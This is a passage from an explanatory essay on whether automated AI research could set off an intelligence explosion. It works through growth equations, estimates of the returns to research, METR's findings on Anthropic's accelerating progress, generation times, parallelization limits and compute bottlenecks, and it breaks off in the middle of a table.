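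Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes 1.5 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas become harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the previous one.

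Growth can accelerate slowly even when $r$ is above 1. In one calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.39, and the growth rate rises tenfold only after software efficiency has doubled about 8.5 times, to more than 350 times its starting level.

The derivation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers what happens when some tasks still require humans. In its model, research capacity can grow no faster than the slower of two processes: the growth of effective compute and AI's takeover of the remaining human tasks. An explosion occurs only if the returns resulting from the slower process are above 1. A company could therefore keep doubling its AI workforce without setting off an explosion if AI took over the last human tasks too slowly.

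### From one doubling to the next

Forethought adds experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test their ideas, to the equation. Its model holds this compute fixed and gives labour and experiments equal weight, which halves the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.3. This smaller exponent, $p$, measures how much parallel labour helps. At 0.3, doubling AI labour speeds up progress by about 23 percent. The returns to research are now $r = p/\beta$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{p-\beta}$.

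A doubling of $A$ thus multiplies the growth rate by $2^{p-\beta}$, and it multiplies the time until the next doubling by the inverse, $2^{\beta-p}$. Because $\beta$ equals $p/r$, each doubling time follows from the last by the rule

$$T_{\text{next}} = T_{\text{last}} \times 2^{\,p(1/r-1)}.$$

To use this rule, we need to know how long the first doubling takes. Forethought estimates that AI software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI. Forethought starts from an estimate by Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. It shortens this to six months to include improvements made after a model's main training, and then to three because more efficient training also makes models more capable.

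Fully automating AI research would immediately speed up progress. Forethought supposes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast as a human. In its equation, the extra systems make progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups between 10 and 28. Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems might already have made the easiest improvements. Dividing the three-month doubling time by 8 gives a first doubling in about eleven days.

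If $r$ is 1.2, Forethought's median estimate, and $p$ is 0.3, each doubling takes about 3.4 percent less time than the one before. Even with this small reduction, infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months. Forethought's full simulation avoids this finite-time singularity by lowering $r$ as the software approaches a ceiling.

If $r$ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. The software still doubles about 12 times in the first year, making it about 4,000 times as good by Forethought's measure. At the recent pace, it would double 4 times and become 16 times as good.

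The following table shows how many months the software would take to improve a thousandfold (10 doublings), a millionfold (20 doublings) and a billionfold (30 doublings) if $r$ stayed constant.

| Returns to research | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1.2$ | 3.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| $r = 1$ | 3.8 | 7.5 | 11 |
| $r = 0.8$ | 4.8 | 13 | 26 |
| $r = 0.6$ | 7.6 | 38 | 159 |
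| Recent pace | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The returns to research make little difference to the first ten doublings, which take between three and eight months in every case with automated research. The last ten take less than two months if $r$ is 1.2, but ten years if it is 0.6. Whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation therefore matters a great deal if a posthuman era requires a billionfold improvement, but hardly at all if a thousandfold improvement is enough.

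A process that slows down can also stay faster than the recent pace for some time. If research starts at eight times that pace, its doubling time must grow eightfold before it falls back to the recent pace. If $r$ is 0.6, this takes 15 doublings and nearly 18 months. If $r$ is 0.9, it takes 90 doublings and more than nine years, during which the software makes over 22 years' worth of progress at the recent pace. A process with $r$ slightly below 1 could go further than one with $r$ slightly above 1 that soon reached a limit.

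But 15 doublings amount to only 3.75 years of software progress at the recent pace. Forethought attributes only half of recent AI progress to software, so the 15 doublings equal a little under two years of AI progress overall. The number of doublings also depends on the size of the initial speed-up. If automation only doubled the pace of research, a process with $r$ at 0.6 would lose the entire speed-up after five doublings.

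A lower $p$ makes growth speed up or slow down more gradually. Eth and Davidson leave duplicated effort out of their numerical examples, which is equivalent to setting $p$ to 1. If $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, and AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With the same $r$ and a $p$ of 0.3, each doubling would take only 9 percent longer than the one before.

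### Estimating the returns

Because $r$ also describes research by humans, it can be estimated before AI takes over the research. Forethought, like Eth and Davidson, considers the estimate from Epoch's study of computer vision the most relevant. The study measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Each time that number doubled, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times. Epoch's 5th-to-95th-percentile range for this figure was 0.8 to 2.4.

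Forethought then makes five adjustments to turn this into an estimate for automated research on fixed hardware.

| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at ever larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
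| Returns fall before research is fully automated | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles the estimate. A company that makes training twice as efficient can use the gain to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that the improvement in capability was equivalent to 1.7 doublings in the number of AI workers, while studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought settled on 2, giving more weight to the experiments.

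The fourth adjustment relies on two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which measured it at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Forethought takes the gap as a sign that some of the gains came from working at new scales of hardware, and multiplies $r$ by 9/16. For the last adjustment, Forethought assumes that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and that $r$ falls steadily to zero along the way. If software advances by three of those orders of magnitude by 2030, $r$ falls by 30 percent.

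The final estimate is close to the original 1.4 only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out, so small changes to any of them can move the result across the threshold. Forethought's median would have been almost exactly 1 if it had used the experiments' figure of 1.7 in the first step, and about 1.5 if it had used the 2.5 from the productivity studies.

Forethought allows for this by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which runs from a third of the median to three times the median. It gives a chance of about 60 percent that progress would at first accelerate. That figure is the share of the range above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it reflects Forethought's judgement and is no more reliable than the range. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rougher research note, gives a chance of about 50 percent that feedback through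 software alone would be enough.

Other kinds of software have given very different results. Epoch's central estimates of $r$ were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7 percent a year, which suggests an $r$ of about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

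A more serious problem with all these estimates is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period they cover, and researchers used it to run more and larger experiments. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. Eth and Davidson's best guess for $r$ is between 1 and 4 before they adjust for this, and between about 0.5 and 2 afterwards. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort, since their average ability may have changed as the field grew.

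Converting better capabilities into extra workers also requires guesswork, so Forethought estimated $r$ from gains in running efficiency alone as well, and got a figure between 1 and 2. This estimate supports the possibility of acceleration without the most speculative step, but it starts from the same computer vision data.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether today's AI is good enough at research to keep its own progress accelerating with no growth in the number of human researchers, the amount of computing power or any other outside input. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their method uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent.

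Better software affects the search for further improvements through two paths. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which helps them do research. The economists multiply the elasticities along each path and add the results. Acceleration is self-sustaining if a 1 percent improvement in software raises the rate at which new improvements arrive by more than 1 percent. In Forethought's equation the two paths contribute $1-\beta$ and $p$, so the condition is again that $p$ exceeds $\beta$, or equivalently that $r$ is above 1. Researchers can also apply the more general version while humans and AI still work together.

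Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Based on how scores have risen with computing power, gaining one point requires software that is roughly 15 percent more efficient. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research about 1, so each additional point takes about 15 percent more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each point gained increases research effort by at least that much.

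The economists' rough calculation suggests it hasn't. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies from around then had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower still.

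That result depends heavily on the return to research. The estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year covers only the main phase of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all AI software. If research effort still triples, the tenfold figure makes the return about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, which is below the 9 percent they calculated. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

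The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite tests in which Claude models and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

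Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might be only what the economists call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computation to zero would halve the total, and no further progress on it would help. This bottleneck limits how far progress can go, whereas Thorstad's research bottleneck limited only its speed. Some kinds of software also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving how it uses the chip can at most double its speed.

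Cunningham and colleagues list several other reasons an acceleration might fade. AI might lack the judgement to choose good research projects, leaving people to choose them. The loop might run short of data or of computing power for training and experiments. Some new algorithms may work well only with more computing power, so inventing them would achieve little while the stock of chips stays fixed. AI's gains could also stay confined to improving algorithms, a case of Chalmers's correlation obstacles. Governments or local opponents could also intervene. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance.

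In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the economists wrote that there was no overwhelming evidence for any of the technical reasons. They called their calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, states the condition as a reproduction number:

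$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain $a$ measures how much a small improvement in AI could increase the productivity of later research, and $\chi$ is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after testing and training. How quickly further progress becomes harder is measured by $\sigma$. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development, and that leads to a larger one still. Burtsev's number plays much the same role as the $k$ in Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor. Applied to Forethought's equation, it equals $r$.

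Under Burtsev's formula, an AI system could be excellent at research and still not set off an explosion. If a company has to discard most of what the system produces, or takes too long to check it, $\chi$ stays low. $\chi$ also falls as research nears the limits of a particular approach to AI. A new approach could raise it again, so there might be several bursts of acceleration with slower periods between them.

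His simulations also show that AI can progress far without self-amplification. With no feedback from AI to research, the transition from broadly competent AI to a much more capable kind takes 72 years. With feedback too weak to bring $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ above 1, it takes 53 years, and with the strongest feedback he tried, less than six months. Nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$ directly, so Burtsev chose their values to show different kinds of behaviour. The simulations therefore can't be used to estimate how long the transition would really take.

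Measurements at a single laboratory can also leave out part of the feedback, because laboratories learn from each other. If each improvement at one of two laboratories led to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other, neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1.

Burtsev warns against inferring self-amplification from rapid progress. A company can progress rapidly because it has more chips or better researchers, even if $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is well below 1. And when $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ has only just passed 1, the acceleration may at first be too slight to notice.

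### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a weak measure of progress, because writing code is only one part of research and more code does not necessarily lead to better models.

Anthropic has a stricter measure, which is whether AI has sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point. It then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November.

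METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and includes three models the company had not released. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of it to AI. METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that could slow progress over the next year. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

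These findings are the best direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't fully check them. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, so its findings do not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold by October.

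Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Staff had reported half that a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled between the two models, the newer one would have to score at least 4.5 points higher for the gain to stay below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent per point. However, the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and more productive researchers still have to share computing power for experiments.

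Forethought's equation helps to explain how staff could feel 12 times as productive while progress only doubled. With $p$ at 0.3, twelve times as much labour makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, close to METR's 1.9. The agreement may be partly luck, because the 1.9 covers a whole year and the 12 covers only the newest model.

AI could double the pace of research without $r$ being above 1. The pace could then stay the same, or fall as ideas became harder to find. To tell whether $r$ is above 1, researchers would have to see whether each new model adds more to the pace than the last. METR found that AI's contribution was growing, but AI is still taking over work from people, which would increase its contribution for a while whatever the value of $r$.

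Measuring the pace might not settle the question quickly, even after full automation. If $r$ were 2.5, the pace would double with roughly every five doublings of software, which would be easy to detect. If $r$ were 1.2, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement in software, would raise the pace by only about 41 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

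## How long each round of improvement takes

In Forethought's equation, software improves continuously, and every gain immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In practice, a company has to build its discoveries into a new system before that system can look for more. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*. He compares the cycle to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the noise grows in steps that are often too short for people to hear. In AI research, each step may last months or years.

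### Shorter and shorter doublings

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave an early mathematical model of an explosion, in which artificial computer scientists speed up the improvement of the computers they run on. Ord reduces the idea to a simple series in which AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. Each time computing speed doubles, these systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so that computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

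If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months. The sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later one also takes a month. Speed then doubles twelve times a year, which is a factor of 4,096. This limit removes the singularity, but computers still become a thousand times as fast only three and a half months after the date when the original series reaches infinity.

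The following table shows how many years the same process takes with different minimum times per doubling.

| Minimum time per doubling | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One month | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Six months | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| One year | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| Two years (no speed-up) | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Any minimum time for each round of improvement, however short, rules out a singularity in which improvement becomes infinite in a finite time. But a minimum of one month adds only two years to the time needed for a billionfold improvement, while a minimum of one year adds 27 years.

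Solomonoff's own model was more gradual because growth depended on buying machines. He supposed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that a research community twice as large would halve it twice as fast. In his main example, enough machines to match the human community cost $100 million, and a project spends $10 million a year on them. The combined community then becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. Depending on spending, this takes about 4.5 to 21.5 years. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

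Even hundredfold growth requires very short rounds of improvement. In Solomonoff's main example, the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold and then about one more year to grow tenfold again. By then, the cost of computing is halving every fifteen days. He pointed out that earlier cost reductions had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. Today, a new chip factory takes years to build.

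### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

Ord's theorem states exactly when a process that improves in rounds reaches infinity on a definite date. Let $T_n$ be the time that round $n$ takes, and $\Delta A_n$ the amount by which it raises the AI's capability, $A$. There is a finite-time singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty .$$

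The first requirement, which Ord calls the *Zeno condition*, is that the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them finish by a definite date. The second, the *boundlessness condition*, is that the gains eventually add up to more than any given amount. A process needs both, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, and even infinitely many gains may have a finite total, as with the machines in the first section whose gains kept halving.

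The Zeno condition holds only if the generation times add up to a finite total, and they can approach zero without doing so. Suppose the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. A thousand rounds then take 7.5 months, a million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. If round $n$ instead takes $1/n^2$ months, all the rounds together take about seven weeks.

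If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the finite gain from each round. Suppose capability $A$ starts at 1 and follows the equation $dA/dt = A^2$, with time in years. If $A$ grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If it instead grows in yearly rounds that each add $A^2$ to $A$, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, which is much faster than exponential growth but still finite at every date.

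In this example the fifth round contains almost eleven doublings, so the average doubling time has fallen to about five weeks. It keeps falling towards zero, although every round still takes a year. Ord therefore warns against predicting a singularity from doubling times. Forethought's equation fits infinitely many doublings into 11 months because it has no minimum generation time.

### Growth faster than exponential

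Smooth equations can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, though only within a narrow range. If capability grows at the rate $f(A)$, each small gain $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$. The time needed to reach infinity is therefore

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)},$$

where $A_0$ is the starting level. The model has a singularity if this time is finite.

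The roboticist Hans Moravec found that surprisingly weak feedback is enough to produce a singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) models computers that generate the knowledge needed to build better computers. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and there is a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) shows that when $f(A)$ is a power of $A$, every growth exponent above 1 gives a singularity, though one only slightly above 1 puts it further in the future.

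He also tried $f(A) = A(1+\log A)$, which grows only slightly faster than $A$. Starting from 1, capability then grows as a double exponential, $e^{e^t-1}$, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at any given time. With $f(A) = A(1+\log A)^2$, capability again reaches a singularity, becoming infinite in a finite time.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred to model technological progress as a double exponential. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) summarises Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology improves exponentially because each stage helps create the next. As technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in improving it, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil accepted that every method eventually runs out of potential, but expected new methods to take over.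 According to Ord, he doubted that growth would lead to a true singularity, because it is hard to see how a finite world could supply infinite knowledge.

Ord suggests how AI research might follow such a curve. If each AI researcher learns a little from the others, its contribution could rise with the logarithm of their number, so $A$ researchers would together contribute in proportion to $A\log A$. He admits that duplicated work or harder problems could easily upset this balance. A process that improves in rounds doesn't need such a balance, because its growth is faster than exponential but has no singularity whenever the percentage gain per round keeps rising without limit and the generation time never falls below some minimum.

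We can infer little about how far growth gets in a given time from whether its equation has a singularity. Forethought's median values give a growth exponent of 1.05, which leads to a singularity, but a billionfold improvement still takes about seven months. Starting at the same growth rate, Moravec's double exponential would get there in less than two months, even though it has no singularity.

Rising growth rates aren't a reliable sign of a singularity either. If AI improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would improve about 310-fold in a year but never reach a singularity. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will lead to a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation, because later growth could be much faster or slower.

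### How an explosion runs out of steam

Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time shortens towards machine timescales, so growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate than at first. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches a ceiling.

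An explosion of this kind stops accelerating when the rounds stop getting shorter, and slows down later, when little room for improvement remains. Most of the progress may come between those two points. In the example with a floor of one month, the accelerating phase produces only five doublings. If the process could cover the ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings, that Forethought assumes for software, those five would be less than a sixth of the total. The other 28 would take a little over two years, plus whatever time the final slowdown added.

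This result depends on every round improving AI by the same percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible but does not demonstrate. With a doubling every month, a thousandfold improvement takes ten months. If each one-month round instead added a fixed amount equal to the starting level, it would take 83 years.

Governments or companies could also impose a minimum time for each round. Ord mentions compulsory pauses at particular levels of capability and limits on how much AI's capability may increase per month. He also suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. In the table above, requiring at least six months per doubling when one month is technically possible delays a billionfold improvement by 11 years.

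### Training new models

How long each round of improvement takes depends heavily on what is being improved. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, through months for better training methods, to seconds for better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's steps and tools. But an AI system that only redesigns its own scaffolding soon runs out of improvements unless the model inside it also gets better, so the fastest kinds of improvement may have the least room for growth.

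Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the training of new models, which took about three months for a leading model in March 2025. With the median values from Forethought's other model, fully automated research would double the quality of AI software about nine times in three months if every gain took effect immediately. If the same AI systems had to do all the research until their successor was trained, they would achieve only about five doublings, because ideas would become harder to find while the workforce did not improve.

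But training doesn't have to keep taking three months. A company that makes training twice as efficient can train an equally capable model in half the time, if enough of the work can run in parallel. Forethought supposes that, without retraining, the pace of software progress would double with every five doublings of software. A sixth doubling, used entirely to speed up training, would halve the retraining time too. The whole cycle would then become twice as fast with every six doublings, so progress would still accelerate.

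Retraining makes more difference in the most extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace of research, retraining means it takes two. But if the returns to research are 1.2, as in Forethought's median estimate, the pace doubles only once for every 20 doublings of software, so the extra doubling that retraining adds makes little difference.

The delay is larger if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought ran simple simulations that start at full automation, with software at first improving roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the simulated growth reaches infinity.

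| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still take 100 days when it starts. The true delay could be longer than in the table, because the simulated company keeps training one system, and starting from scratch each time would lose the benefit of all earlier training. The simulations also set no minimum generation time. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum eventually, and notes that Eth and Davidson, who considered an AI that keeps speeding up its own training, don't claim that it could do so forever.

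Some improvements need no retraining. Companies can give an existing model better instructions and tools, or store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on fewer chips. Forethought thinks that large enough gains of this kind could allow a very fast explosion without training a new model from scratch. The estimate of $r$ from running efficiency alone, between 1 and 2, gives this some support because it suggests that a loop of such improvements could speed up on its own. It is less clear how far the loop could go. Ord's doubts about scaffolding apply here too, because a company can cut a model's running costs only so far without changing the model itself.

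If an intelligence explosion ends because a government intervenes or a war cuts off the supply of chips, slow training means AI will have made less progress by then. If the explosion ends at a technical ceiling, AI still reaches the same level, but later.

### Research that cannot be divided without limit

More researchers can shorten a round only if they have different useful things to do at the same time. Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that models of explosive growth have left out this limit. Trammell acknowledges that the usual equations allow for some duplicated work, but they assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are.

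In Forethought's equation, each doubling of parallel labour speeds up progress by 23 percent. If software starts out doubling every three months, the equation implies that about 50 trillion times as much labour would double it every ten minutes. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

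AI research has similar sequences, because many computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a laboratory can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. It also cannot avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every combination with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

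Coordination is also difficult, since a million AI researchers have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. In his model, either the supply of research labour and equipment or this technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer.

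An explosion can therefore slow down even when AI labour is plentiful. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the limit on parallelization makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than AI software, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not make it rise indefinitely. AI would then enter the kind of fast exponential phase that Ord expects a minimum generation time to produce.

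Trammell's argument weakens the case for inferring an explosion from past estimates of $r$. He thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than any difficulty in using them. Past progress would then be poor evidence of what happens when researchers become extremely numerous. In his model, an explosion on fixed hardware requires an $r$ of at least 1, but an $r$ above 1 doesn't guarantee one.

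AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Solomonoff went further in an afterthought to his 1985 essay, where he argued that a machine with $n$ times the capacity would do much more than $n$ times as much science, because its parts could exchange ideas in far more detail than two people can in conversation. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from easier coordination but argues that the number of researchers who could work usefully at once would still be limited.

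AI could also speed up research without adding workers. Each system could become better at choosing what to investigate, and AI researchers presumably wouldn't leave to found rival companies. Trammell also expects developers to make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams, although today's copies are much too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

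Researchers have barely begun to measure how much AI research can be done in parallel. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size can increase.

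## Computing power for experiments

However well AI researchers coordinate, they still need computers to test their ideas. To find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it and measure the result. If a laboratory suddenly gained a million tireless researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips.

Running AI researchers takes chips too, but perhaps not many. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that meets two conditions: it does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best coder, and the company could run 30 copies of it for each human researcher with 5 percent of its compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 percent on the final training of models. Automation could therefore multiply a laboratory's labour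 hundreds of times while leaving it with about as many chips for experiments as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves open how a company should divide its chips between running AI researchers and running experiments.

### The most that unlimited labour can add

To describe how well one input can replace another, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is

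$$E = \left[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $E$ is the research effort in the growth equation, $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily a laboratory can switch between compute and labour. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per worker by $\sigma$ percent. At an elasticity of zero, compute and labour only work in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

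To find the greatest possible speed-up, measure both inputs relative to today, so that $K$, $L$ and $E$ all start at 1. Then hold $K$ at 1 and let $L$ grow without limit. If $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches $\gamma^{1/\rho}$. With equal weights this is

$$E_{\max} = 2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

The cap is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, about 5 at 0.7, and 32 at about 0.83. There is no cap at an elasticity of 1, where the function becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, or above 1.

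Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, treats the cap as a maximum speed for software progress. If the cap is 32, a laboratory with unlimited superintelligent researchers would improve its software 32 times as fast as today, and more or smarter researchers would not speed it up further. Economic estimates from other industries imply caps between about 2 and 100. The 32-fold example assumes that the pace of progress rises in proportion to research effort. If duplicated work reduces $\lambda$ to 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 8 times as fast.

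### What a cap does to duration

Once research effort stops growing, the growth equation becomes $dA/dt = cA^{1-\beta}$, where $c$ is a constant. Its solution is

$$A(t) = \left(A_0^{\beta} + \beta c\,t\right)^{1/\beta},$$

so software eventually improves only as a power of time. If $\beta$ is 0.25, it is the fourth power. The growth rate then falls in proportion to $1/t$, and each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last. This is the precise sense in which an explosion fizzles out: the software keeps improving and will pass any given level if people wait long enough, but the wait becomes very long. Suppose that software is doubling every month when research effort reaches its cap. The next ten doublings take 27 months, the ten after that take almost 13 years, and another ten take 72 years.

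A cap on speed therefore also limits how far software can improve before progress slows to today's pace. Ideas get harder to find as software improves, and this cancels the whole speed-up by the time software has improved by a factor of $E_{\max}^{\lambda/\beta}$. The table gives this factor for $\beta = 0.25$.

| Elasticity of substitution | Cap on research effort | Improvement before the pace falls back, no duplicated work | Same, with $\lambda = 0.6$ |
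|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 16-fold | 5-fold |
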